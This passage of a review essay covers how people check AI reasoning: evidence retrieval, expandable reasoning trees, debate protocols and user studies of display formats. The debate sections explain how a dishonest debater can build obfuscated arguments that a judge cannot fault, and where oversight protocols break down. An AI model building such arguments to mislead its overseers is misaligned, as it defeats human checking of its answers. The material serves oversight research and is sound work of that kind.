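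Selective evidence is harder to notice, because each passage may fully support its claim. A system that searches for text resembling its own answer, as the one in Irons and colleagues' experiment did, may never retrieve the paragraph that contradicts that answer. Si and colleagues' search system found every sentence needed to check a claim in 81.5% of cases. When it missed some, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%. The people who read the passages also did worse, and they could not tell from the ten paragraphs they were given that any evidence was missing.

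A designer can reduce this problem by searching for contradicting passages too. Jain and colleagues trained their model to do this, but they warned participants that a guaranteed quotation "might still be untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant". An evaluator who suspects the selection is one-sided should be able to open the source or run her own search.

Some claims can't be settled by any single passage. One false claim in Si and colleagues' study was that the Bee Gees toured eleven times. The retrieved paragraphs mentioned several tours but didn't rule out others. One participant reported finding nothing about eleven tours and judged the claim true anyway. To check a total, an evaluator needs a source that gives the number or a list that she knows is complete.

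Other answers, such as the weekday total in the bus sum, don't appear in any source because the model has to work them out. Cited passages can confirm the numbers that go into the calculation, but not the calculation itself.

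## Opening a reasoning tree on request when time is short

An evaluator can check every line of the bus sum in a minute, but a long calculation may have hundreds of lines. Her inspection budget is the number of steps she can check, or the time she can spend, on one answer. An expandable view suits answers that are much too big for this budget. It first shows the conclusion and the claims that directly support it. She opens the claim that looks most doubtful, sees what supports it, and continues downwards until she finds a fault or runs out of budget.

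### Twelve checks in a tree of 121 nodes

Suppose an AI system estimates how many people take a bus on a weekday in a region with three counties. Each county has three towns, each town has three depots, and each depot runs three routes. The tree has 121 nodes: 1 regional total, 3 county figures, 9 town figures, 27 depot figures and 81 route figures. The system has miscalculated the figure for one route, and the evaluator has time to check 12 nodes.

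If she picks 12 nodes at random and always recognises the fault when she sees it, her chance of finding it is 12 in 121 (9.9%). If she knows the fault must be in a route, she can check only routes and raise her chance to 12 in 81 (14.8%).

She can also descend through the tree. She compares the three counties, opens the most doubtful one, compares its three towns, and does the same for the depots and routes. This also takes 12 checks. If she chooses the right branch with probability 0.9 at each level, whatever happened at the levels above, her chance of reaching the faulty route is

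0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 65.6%

The advantage grows with the size of the tree. A tree with eight such levels has 9,841 nodes. Descending through it takes 24 checks and succeeds 43.0% of the time, while 24 random checks succeed 0.24% of the time.

The 0.9 assumes that the figures higher up give some sign of the fault below. Suppose most routes carry about 3,000 passengers and the faulty figure should be 3,240. The system might have added a zero, or it might have swapped two digits, as in version A of the bus sum.

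| Level | Usual figure | With a route at 32,400 | With a route at 3,420 |
|---|---|---|---|
| County | About 81,000 | About 110,000 | About 81,200 |
| Town | About 27,000 | About 56,000 | About 27,200 |
| Depot | About 9,000 | About 38,000 | About 9,200 |
| Route | About 3,000 | 32,400 | 3,420 |

The extra zero makes one county look too big, and the difference becomes more obvious at each level. The swapped digits also make every figure above them wrong, but only by 180 passengers, less than the ordinary differences between counties. The evaluator would have to redo the route's multiplication to notice the swap.

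Where the parent figures don't help her choose, she has to guess, and she will be right one time in three. The next table assumes she still chooses correctly 90% of the time at the other levels.

| Levels without a sign | Chance of reaching the faulty route |
|---|---|
| None | 65.6% |
| One | 24.3% |
| Two | 9.0% |
| Three | 3.3% |
| All four | 1.2% |

With two such levels, working down the tree is already slightly worse than checking at random. She spends nine of her 12 checks on counties, towns and depots, and those checks are wasted if she can't use the figures to decide which branch to follow. If she is equally unsure at every level, she has to choose correctly at least 56% of the time at each one to do better than checking at random.

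Finding no fault is also stronger evidence that the answer is right when the signs are good. If half of all such answers contain one faulty route and she never raises a false alarm, a descent with 90% correct choices that finds no fault lowers the chance that the answer is wrong from 50% to 26%, while 12 random checks that find no fault lower it only to 47%.

Descending can also reduce false alarms if she rejects the answer only for a faulty route and uses her doubts about counties, towns and depots only to decide what to open. If she wrongly faults 5% of correct figures, she will reject 14% of correct answers after judging three routes, compared with 46% if she rejected an answer whenever any of the 12 figures looked wrong.

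A missing step, as in version B, takes more work to find, because she also has to do the sufficiency check at each level. If that counts as one more check per level, she can go down only three levels with 12 checks.

### Proofs written in levels

Mathematicians proposed displays of this kind long before language models existed. *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2014) describes a format that Uri Leron suggested in 1983. The top level of a proof summarises its main ideas, the next explains how to carry out each idea, and lower levels fill in the details. A passage called an "elevator" may come between two levels to explain why the proof takes the direction it does. Leron illustrated the format with a proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. He thought it would suit long proofs whose structure is hard to see in ordinary prose.

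Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, came to a similar format through programming. He recalls in *How to Write a Proof* (1993) that he got lost in the details of ordinary proofs and could not keep track of what he had proved. Programmers already handled complexity by arranging their work in a hierarchy, so he did the same with proofs.

In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport (2011) rewrites a calculus textbook's four-sentence proof that a function with a positive derivative throughout an interval is increasing there. His version has five numbered steps, each with a short proof that cites the earlier steps it depends on. On a screen, a reader would first see the theorem, then the five steps, and then the proof of any step she chose to open. She could stop once satisfied that a statement was true. A writer can therefore add detail without making the main argument harder to follow.

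Lamport also requires every proof, at every level, to end with a step that establishes the exact statement being proved. The textbook proof had no such step. It showed that the function is larger at the second of two points in the interval, but not why this proves the theorem. That gap is easy to fill, but the rule is also useful for more serious gaps, because it gives the reader a node to open to check whether the supports are sufficient. In version B of the bus sum, the system would have had to write down why 12 buses, 9 trips and 40 passengers give a weekday total.

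Opening a step can also reveal gaps. One step of the textbook proof applies the mean value theorem, which requires the function to be continuous. When Lamport expanded that step, he found the proof never mentioned continuity or the earlier theorem that guarantees it. He recommends imagining a curious child who asks "Why?" after every assertion. But a writer who does this is checking her own proof, and an evaluator may only have time to ask "Why?" a few times.

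Neither Leron's proposal nor Lamport's rewritten example included a test on readers. Leron wrote that he knew of no way to prove or disprove his claims for the format. Fuller and colleagues knew of no experiment that supported the claimed benefits, but they note that later writers sometimes presented those benefits as established.

They therefore ran two studies. In the first, they interviewed undergraduates who had read structured proofs. Some students liked the summaries, but many complained that the proofs "jumped around" and made them search the text for related information. In the second, larger study, students who had read a structured proof were better at recognising a good summary of it than students who had read an ordinary version. The structured-proof group did somewhat worse at explaining why claims were justified, applying the ideas elsewhere and illustrating them with examples,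 although most of these differences were not statistically significant.

For someone looking for errors, the weaker result on justification matters more than the better result on summaries, because she has to judge whether each claim follows from its supports. But the students read every level as one text instead of choosing which parts to open, and their task was to understand valid proofs. Some reviewers also thought the structured version of the prime-number proof was needlessly complicated, so a better-written version might have produced stronger results.

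Fuller and colleagues also describe an experiment with "e-proofs", on-screen proofs that highlight logical connections and explain them on request. Students who used them scored no better on immediate or later tests than students who read the proof as plain text. They scored significantly worse than students who saw the proof in a lecture.

Some evidence, again about comprehension, supports showing the conclusion first, as an expandable tree does. Dee-Lucas and Larkin (1990), in *Organization and Comprehensibility in Scientific Proofs, or 'Consider a Particle p....'*, compared two orders for scientific texts in three experiments with 70 undergraduates. Texts that gave the proof before the principle it established were harder to understand than texts that gave the principle first, and they left readers with a less complete picture of the material.

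### Letting an opponent choose what to open

An evaluator who can't tell which branch is faulty could ask someone who can. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving this job to a second AI system. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each system wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

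Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. All the arguments for and against each place would form an enormous tree, but the judge follows only one path through it. They argue that this path is evidence about the whole tree if both debaters are strong, because each will have chosen the best reply available. A debater who abandons an argument and starts another, for example by proposing Hawaii, loses.

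Another of their examples shows how much work this can save. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some large number, and Bob thinks she is lying. For numbers up to about a million, the debate would go like this:

1. Alice also states how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. Subtraction gives the number in the upper half.
2. If her total is false, at least one of the two half-counts must be false. Bob names one.
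3. Alice splits that half in the same way, and Bob again chooses the part with the false count.
4. After about 20 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

The judge does about 20 subtractions and tests one number instead of testing a million. Bob tells her which half looks suspicious, so she never has to notice it herself. In the bus example, an opponent who knew which route was wrong would raise the probability of a correct choice from 0.9, or from one in three, to almost 1.

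The method depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question. In their experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels chosen by two competing programs. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. With the number of pixels fixed, choosing them well made a large difference. But subclaims in an argument can be false or ambiguous, unlike the revealed pixels, which were always genuine and easy to read.

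### When neither side can find the fault

Bob can guide the judge only if he knows which branch is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano use the term "obfuscated argument" for an argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of smaller numbers nobody has found. A quick mathematical test shows that such factors exist without revealing them. A dishonest debater can still claim that there are none, and split the claim in two:

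- No prime factor is smaller than X.
- No prime factor is larger than X.

At least one of these claims is false, but with a suitable choice of X, the honest debater can't tell which without making progress on finding the factors. If the judge opens one, the dishonest debater splits it again. Almost any small range the judge ends up checking will contain no factor, so the step she sees will almost always be correct. This is the same as descending the bus tree when nothing in the parent nodes indicates where the error is, but with far more leaves.

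A judge could probably see through this argument, because the honest debater could explain that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. Barnes and Christiano were more concerned about ordinary arguments. As far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. The only easy way to find the flaw was to look at every node.

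They also describe how a debater might construct such an argument. The debater chooses a subclaim that sounds reasonable, would support the answer, and is probably true if the answer is right but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Repeating this many times produces either a true conclusion or a set of false subclaims that together support a false conclusion. The debater doesn't have to know which subclaims are false.

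The honest arguments were hard to verify too. Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than half of two honest trees, and each already contained about 30 nodes. At the leaves, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

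They conclude that people can trust a tree only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion will be right unless many parts are wrong. Robustness helps a great deal. If a false conclusion required at least 20 faulty nodes out of 121, 12 random checks would include at least one of them about 90% of the time.

Checking everything isn't always possible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system might reach an answer by a short route that people can't follow, while a version they could check would be too long for the system to write out. That is why researchers want protocols that explore only one path.

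### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do. Bob no longer has to find the fault. He only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice loses her advantage if she can't show that his estimates are wrong. The debate works like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates how likely the answer is to be true.
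2. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim to examine and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Alice earns points in each round if she correctly identifies the direction of an error in Bob's probabilities. She earns more for larger errors, and Bob loses as many points as she gains.

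Suppose Alice defends a false claim with three subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a one-in-three chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses, she splits it into three again, and Bob now gives each part a one-in-nine chance. After four levels, the chance is 1 in 81. The person who checks the last subclaim will almost certainly find it true, so Bob's estimate was wrong by only about 1.2 percentage points. Alice gains very little, and Bob can doubt the main claim without locating the fault.

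The protocol also makes some correct arguments harder to defend. Bob can assign slightly low probabilities to many true subclaims, and these small doubts may be enough to cast doubt on the conclusion. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a number, ρ (the Greek letter rho). If each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

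chance that the combined answer changes ≤ ρ × ε

An argument is more stable when ρ is smaller. In their example, a claim rests on whether most studies support a drug, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. By contrast, if a conclusion requires all 100 subclaims to be true, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each could add up to certainty that one is false.

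When Alice can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. It rejects more true answers in order to protect against false ones. This may be the right choice for training a powerful AI system, but it leaves part of Barnes and Christiano's problem unsolved, because their honest physics arguments were long and could fail if any one of many nodes was wrong.

There is also a practical limit, because the calculation Bob needs in the proof grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, but the July 2026 version corrects the error. The result is mathematical and assumes that the human judgment at the bottom is right. It doesn't show how well people would judge the last step or how well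 the systems would play after training.

### What people do with interactive displays

Most evaluators have no opponent to guide them and must choose for themselves what to open. *Seeing the reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this choice with 68 people verifying facts. An AI system's explanation appeared immediately, after a delay, or only when the person asked for it. The researchers also varied whether the explanation was correct and whether it expressed certainty, uncertainty or neither.

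The timing made no significant difference, though with 68 people the study could have missed a modest effect. Correct explanations and expressions of certainty increased people's trust, their confidence in their decisions and their willingness to take the AI's advice, while expressions of uncertainty reduced all three. These outcomes show how people felt about the advice and whether they followed it, but not whether opening an explanation on request helps them detect errors. Asking for one explanation is also a much easier decision than choosing a branch of a large tree.

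ReasonDiag offers more guidance. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built it for reasoning texts that can exceed 100 steps and describe it in *When the Chain Breaks*. It splits a text into sentences and uses a language model to work out which sentences depend on which. It then checks factual claims against web searches and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

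The display marks suspect steps in red and puts a red outline around any step that depends on one, even if the dependent step itself looks correct. The bus tree with swapped digits lacked this warning. One participant, a mathematics student, used the display on a calculation with 97 steps. She selected the final answer, saw the red outline, and followed the red path back to its source, a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there.

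However, the signs are often wrong. Chen and colleagues tested the automatic checks on 13 reasoning texts containing 1,171 checkable sentences that annotators had labelled. For comparison, they gave GPT-5 two sets of instructions from earlier error-detection benchmarks. Precision is the share of flagged steps that contain an error, and recall is the share of steps with errors that the check flags.

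| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 (a combined score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 30.6% | 80.1% | 0.386 |
| GPT-5, BIG-Bench instructions | 43.2% | 65.8% | 0.470 |
| GPT-5, DeltaBench instructions | 5.1% | 4.1% | 0.044 |

On average, about seven in ten of ReasonDiag's flags were false alarms, and the rate varied widely between texts. In one text with 154 checkable sentences, the system found every error, but only 5% of its flags were correct. An evaluator limited to 12 checks on that text could easily use them all on sound steps.

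Chen and colleagues chose to favour recall, arguing that a missed error may force a user to search the whole text, while a false flag requires only an extra check. This makes sense if the user has time for those checks. They also found that 44.48% of the false flags came from errors that spread, where the system wrongly faulted an early step and then faulted many later steps that depended on it. A user who traces a cluster of flags back to the first one may be able to dismiss them all together.

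The user study was much weaker than the test of the automatic checks. Sixteen participants used ReasonDiag on two flawed reasoning texts, then rated it and gave interviews. On average, they gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. The researchers did not report how many errors the participants found, and nobody used a plain-text version for comparison. The paper's claim that ReasonDiag works better than reading plain text therefore rests on participants' opinions. Participants found it hard to follow the lines when many steps were connected, and one said working out the cause of an error still took a fair amount of reasoning.

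*Interactive Reasoning* compared Hippo, an interface that shows reasoning as a tree, with plain text that people could edit. Sixteen people used both to consider dilemmas such as whether to confront a friend who takes advantage of their hospitality. Such questions have no agreed right answer, so there were no errors to find and the study could measure only people's reactions. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated Hippo higher for understanding the reasoning (6.44 against 5.19), control over it (5.75 against 4.19) and awareness of its assumptions (6.25 against 4.69). One participant said of the plain text, "I don't know where to start."

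Noticing an assumption could help someone find a mistake, but a person can feel aware of assumptions and still miss a false one. Hippo also stopped at certain nodes to ask for the user's views, and the researchers think this may explain part of the difference in awareness. An expandable view without those questions might not have the same effect.

Participants' use of the tree is more informative than their ratings. Hippo showed every node as the model produced it. Nobody collapsed a branch while the tree was growing, and only three people did so afterwards. Participants explained that they wanted to see all the reasoning as it appeared. One suggested showing only the top of the tree at first and letting users expand it. These people had no strict time limit and were not looking for a planted error, so they had little reason to be selective. Even so, a designer can't assume that people will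 reduce the detail just because the display lets them collapse branches.

Both systems rearrange text that a model has already written, so whatever that text leaves out can be missing from their trees too. They can only show reasoning that the developer releases. According to Chen and colleagues, in March 2026 the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude interfaces showed summaries of the models' reasoning, while DeepSeek and Qwen showed the full text. If a summary leaves out the part that contains an error, a reader won't find the error even by opening every node.

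Zhou and colleagues measured how well people found errors with the interactive displays iCoT, iPoT and iGraph. But none of the studies described here gave people a fixed number of nodes to open in a reasoning tree, recorded which ones they chose, and checked whether they reached the fault. Ought's experiment with music reviews came close, but each question went to a different judge, so it couldn't show how one person chooses which nodes to open when the number is limited. The 90% in the bus example is therefore only an assumption. People's real rate of correct choices could be above or below the 56% at which descending starts to beat random checks, and it probably varies with the kind of error.

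## Experiments that set the formats side by side

Zhou and colleagues measured how often people found a mistake when the same solution appeared in different forms, and people did worst with plain text. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) conclude in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* that plain chains of thought help people check answers more than plans or lists of subquestions do. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments compared different things and some of the differences in the second are small enough to be due to chance.

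### Four displays of the same solutions

Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates from two American universities and excluded four who answered implausibly fast or slowly. Each of the other 125 used one randomly chosen display to judge whether ten solutions to grade-school word problems, each four to seven steps long, were correct. Students had no time limit, and if they thought a solution was wrong, they also had to type the number of the faulty step.

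To keep the reasoning the same across displays, the researchers had a model tag the facts, steps, formulas and calculations in each solution. Another model then combined the tagged version with a fixed template to produce each display. The plain version gave the problem, the explanation in paragraphs and the answer. The stepped version (iCoT) showed the text one step at a time. The pseudo-code version (iPoT) showed each step as a line of simplified program code. The graph version (iGraph) showed quantities as nodes joined by operations.

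| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays did significantly better than plain text on both verdicts and faulty steps, even after correcting for multiple comparisons. The weakest of these results was for stepped text (p = 0.047 for verdicts). The three did not differ significantly from each other on verdicts, and none was significantly faster than plain text.

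Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who answered "incorrect" every time would have been right 90% of the time, which is better than any of the four groups did. Zhou and colleagues wanted each student to see nine kinds of error, and they thought that adding nine correct solutions would tire people out. Every group had the same mix, so the mix alone doesn't explain why the groups differed. But a display that only made students more suspicious would also have raised their scores.

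The published accuracy still limits what the students' sensitivity could have been. With nine wrong solutions in ten,

accuracy = 0.9 × sensitivity + 0.1 × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate has to be between 0 and 100%, which gives these ranges:

| Display | Lowest possible sensitivity | Highest possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 70.6% | 81.7% |
| Stepped text | 78.4% | 89.6% |
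| Pseudo-code | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| Graph | 84.0% | 95.1% |

The ranges for plain text and the graph don't overlap, so students with the graph flagged more of the wrong solutions, regardless of how many correct ones they also flagged. The other two ranges overlap with the one for plain text, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether students with those displays flagged more wrong solutions than those with plain text. The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms because each student saw only one correct solution, which gives about 31 verdicts on correct solutions per display.

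The localization results are better evidence, because a student can't find the wrong step just by being suspicious. Someone who flagged every solution and picked a step at random would find the wrong step 14% to 25% of the time. The paper doesn't make clear whether its localization figures are percentages of all the wrong solutions or only of those that students flagged. If they are percentages of the flagged ones, students found the wrong step in 47% to 54% of all wrong solutions with plain text and in 72% to 81% with the graph. On either reading, students did much better with the graph.

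The paper's statistics contain some errors. Zhou and colleagues report the same test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for verdicts, localization and time. H measures how far several groups differ when all the scores are ranked together, and three different outcomes would almost never produce the same value to two decimal places. The result is especially doubtful for time, where none of the follow-up comparisons was significant. One follow-up test for localization also has an impossible value, U = 300.8. U counts the pairs of people, one from each group, in which the first did better, with ties counting as half, so it must be a whole number or end in .5. These errors look like copying mistakes and don't change the percentages, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact p-values.

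### What the interactive displays added

The interactive displays also had aids that the plain text lacked. They put the problem beside the explanation, listed the key quantities below it, and gave each quantity its own colour wherever it appeared. The stepped text and the graph also showed one step at a time.

Plain text and stepped text both present the reasoning as sentences, so comparing them gives an idea of how much these aids contributed. Stepped text scored 7.1 points higher than plain text on correct verdicts and 13.2 points higher on localization. The graph scored a further 5.0 and 5.9 points higher than stepped text. Stepped text therefore achieved about two-thirds of the graph's localization gain over plain text, and a designer could add the same aids to any prose explanation.

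The experiment can't show which aid mattered. It was plausibly the list of quantities. In version B of the bus sum, which counts the weekend buses, a panel listing "12 buses, 3 weekend only" next to the reasoning would keep the overlooked words in view. Colour is less likely, since students in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment flagged fewer wrong answers when the reasoning had coloured highlights. But those highlights marked whole facts, while the ones in this experiment marked individual quantities, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

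The nine kinds of error included wrong calculations, contradictory steps, missing steps and wrong unit conversions. The displays did not differ significantly for any single kind. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit applies to errors in general. That is possible, but each student saw each kind only once. With about 31 verdicts per display for each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a large difference, so the results don't show whether a graph makes a missing step easier to notice.

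### Six ways of writing the reasoning

Lim and colleagues did test subquestions. They had GPT-5 solve the same problems with six different prompts, which produced:

- an answer without reasoning
- a plain chain of thought
- several chains of thought, with a vote on the answer
- a plan followed by its execution ("plan-and-solve")
- an ordered list of subquestions, each answered with the help of the earlier answers ("least-to-most")
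- a solution that follows a general template for problems of that type ("buffer of thoughts").

Lim and colleagues recruited students from classes at their own institution. Sixty-four started and 50 finished in time. Each student worked on school arithmetic, logic puzzles or factual questions that combine several sources. To test error detection, the researchers showed each student one problem in all six formats, in random order, with an error planted in some of them. For each format, the student could name a faulty step, answer "no error" or say that she couldn't determine where the error was. The researchers counted this last answer as flagging an error.

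| Format | Flawed reasoning flagged | Correct reasoning flagged | Right step, when students named one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 25 of 26 (96.2%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |
| Plain chain of thought | 22 of 24 (91.7%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Several chains | 43 of 46 (93.5%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |
| Plan-and-solve | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
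| List of subquestions | 24 of 26 (92.3%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Template | 26 of 27 (96.3%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |

Lim and colleagues emphasise that the false-alarm rate for the list of subquestions was about 2.7 times the rate for plain chains of thought. They don't report a significance test, and the ratio comes from five false alarms against two. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives p ≈ 0.24. If the seven false alarms had fallen at random among the 50 verdicts, a split at least as unlikely as this one would have occurred about 24% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a rate about 7 percentage points lower with subquestions to one about 34 points higher.

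The other two measures don't show a clear difference between the formats either. Students missed two flawed solutions in each format, and the difference in localization, 21 of 22 against 19 of 21, could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.61). Subquestions could therefore be slightly better than prose, equally good or a good deal worse. It would not be surprising if they caused more false alarms, since more parts give a checker more chances to raise one, but these counts don't establish that they do.

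With plan-and-solve, however, students who named a step picked the right one in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 21 of 22 for plain chains of thought (p ≈ 0.004). The p-value is still about 0.02 after a correction for comparing five formats with plain prose. Students did about as badly with the template format as with plan-and-solve. The p-values are approximate because the calculations treat the verdicts on two formats as independent, although the same 50 students gave both.

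Students flagged 23 of the 24 flawed plan-and-solve solutions but often named a different step from the one in the scoring key. The format may explain this, because the same wrong quantity can appear both in the plan and in the step that carries it out. If a plan for the bus sum said "multiply the 12 buses by 9 trips" and a later step did so, two careful readers could reasonably name different steps. None of the 12 students who found the right step also chose the kind of error listed in the key, compared with 11 of 19 for subquestions and 10 of 21 for plain prose. This too suggests that students and researchers understood the errors differently.

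Several features of the experiment make its results harder to interpret:

- In the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the subquestion and template formats. A flawed list of subquestions could therefore concern facts, arithmetic or logic, while a flawed chain of thought could concern only arithmetic or logic. The published counts combine all three. The comparison between plain prose and plan-and-solve doesn't have this problem.
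- Localization leaves out students who said they couldn't determine the step. There were three of them for flawed lists of subquestions and none for plain prose. As a share of all flawed solutions, students located 19 of 26 errors (73%) with subquestions and 21 of 24 (88%) with prose, which is still within chance (p ≈ 0.29).
- Each student saw one problem six times. Once she had worked out the answer, or seen a correct solution, she could recognise a wrong one in the next display without following its steps.

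The repetition may explain why students flagged 25 of 26 errors even when they saw an answer without reasoning. That left little room for the experiment to show that any format for the reasoning helps people catch more. The random order kept the repetition from favouring any one format, but the repetition probably still made the formats look more alike than they are.

On a separate problem, Lim and colleagues asked students which step introduced an important supporting fact, rule or check. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is no more than chance, the students' agreement was 0.05 for lists of subquestions and 0.07 for plain chains of thought. Agreement on which step contributed most directly to the answer was 0.19 for subquestions and 0.30 for chains of thought. Subquestions did not give these readers a shared idea of which parts mattered, which is a problem if an evaluator has time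 to check only a few.

### An argument map against the same argument in text

An argument map is a diagram of claims, with arrows showing which claims support or count against others. It resembles a subquestion tree but uses statements instead of questions. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have long used such maps in education and to organise group deliberation, and tests whether a map helps people judge an AI system's reasoning.

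For each question, GPT-5.4 wrote an argument map, and the researchers turned the map into either an interactive graph or a text with headings and bullet points. The text was therefore organised and contained the same information, which makes this a stricter comparison than one with plain paragraphs. Each node of the graph showed a few words, and participants could hover over it to read the full sentence. They could also open and close branches.

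The 204 participants, recruited online, used either the graph or the text for 15 questions. About half worked on word puzzles, such as tracking seven objects as people swap them. The others worked on visual puzzles, finding the missing picture in a pattern. All participants first answered each question on their own, then read the AI's reasoning and could change their answer. For five of the 15 questions, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

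On the word puzzles, people who saw the graph followed wrong reasoning 14.4 percentage points less often than people who read the text (p = 0.033), and gave the correct answer instead 12.7 points more often (p = 0.040). The benefit came from the hard puzzles, where these differences were 19.9 and 18.2 points (both p = 0.002). There was no significant difference on the easy ones.

Some of the graph's benefit on hard puzzles may have come from making people more suspicious of answers in general. People's overall rate of accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones rose by only 5.7 points, which was not quite significant (p = 0.064). The reasoning was wrong in four of the ten hard questions, and people with the graph followed wrong reasoning 19.9 points less often, which should have raised the overall rate by about 8 points. The shortfall implies that they also rejected correct answers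 roughly 4 points more often. Across the whole experiment, the graph reduced acceptance of wrong answers and increased rejection of correct ones more strongly among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking.

On the visual puzzles, people did worse with the graph than with text. They corrected wrong answers 23.3 points less often and rejected correct answers 18.6 points more often (both p < 0.001), on easy and hard puzzles alike. They also spent less time on each question (28.2 seconds versus 36.7). Wang and colleagues think the graph suits word puzzles because each node corresponds to a logical step. With a visual puzzle, people had to translate between the picture and a diagram of sentences about it. Many participants asked for marks on the picture itself.

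The experiment didn't measure localization, since participants only had to choose an answer. It also tested only one style of map, so it doesn't show that every diagram would hurt performance on visual tasks.

Other comparisons measure understanding rather than the ability to find errors. *Structsum Generation for Faster Text Comprehension* (2024) gave people a text, a simplified mind map of it, or both, and timed them on questions about the content. They answered 97.7% correctly with the mind map and 94.3% with the text. In the comparison with tables, they answered 95.6% correctly with the table and 94.1% with the text. Accuracy was high in every format, and nobody had to judge whether the content was true. *ReTrace* compares two interactive displays of reasoning with the raw text, but it too measures comprehension, along with workload and trust.

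### Why the results seem to disagree

The three experiments used different structured displays and compared them with different kinds of text.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Lim and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured display | Graph of quantities | List of subquestions | Argument map |
| Text it competed with | Paragraphs | Chain of thought in steps | Headings and bullet points |
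| Same reasoning in both | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of reasoning that was wrong | 90% | About half | One-third |
| Result | Graph better | No clear difference | Map better on hard word puzzles, worse on visual ones |

A list of subquestions puts the parts in order but doesn't show how they connect. In the bus sum, a reader of the list has to notice that the 81 in the third question came from the second. The graph and the argument map draw such links as lines. None of the three experiments tested a tree in which questions branch into smaller questions, so neither the lack of a clear difference in Lim and colleagues' experiment nor the good results for graphs show whether such a tree would succeed.

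Lim and colleagues also changed the reasoning along with the format. GPT-5 wrote a new solution for each prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that differences in length, wording and detail could explain some of the results. A badly phrased subquestion could cancel out a benefit of the layout. Zhou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same reasoning in several formats.

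Interactivity probably explains more of the disagreement. Lim and colleagues showed finished text. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain in localization appeared when the display kept the reasoning in sentences but added colours, controls and a list of quantities. These results fit the idea that the aids around the reasoning matter more than whether a model writes it as questions. An experiment that gave the same aids to prose and to subquestions could test this.

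The problems in Lim and colleagues' experiment were also short and easy. The researchers kept a problem only if GPT-5 solved it with all six prompts, which left 27 of 140, with about four steps each. Structure helps little when a reader can hold the whole solution in mind, and Wang and colleagues likewise found a significant advantage only on hard word puzzles. The problems in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were easy for undergraduates too, but students with plain text missed at least 18% of the errors, which left room for a better display to help.

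The results may differ for long reasoning texts. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users before building ReasonDiag, and eight said they checked such texts at least sometimes. Several complained that the reasoning was too long and had no summary, and four said they had trouble tracing conclusions back to their premises. A four-step solution doesn't cause these problems, and neither Lim and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested anything longer than a few steps, so their results can't show what happens over a hundred steps, where a tree might help most.

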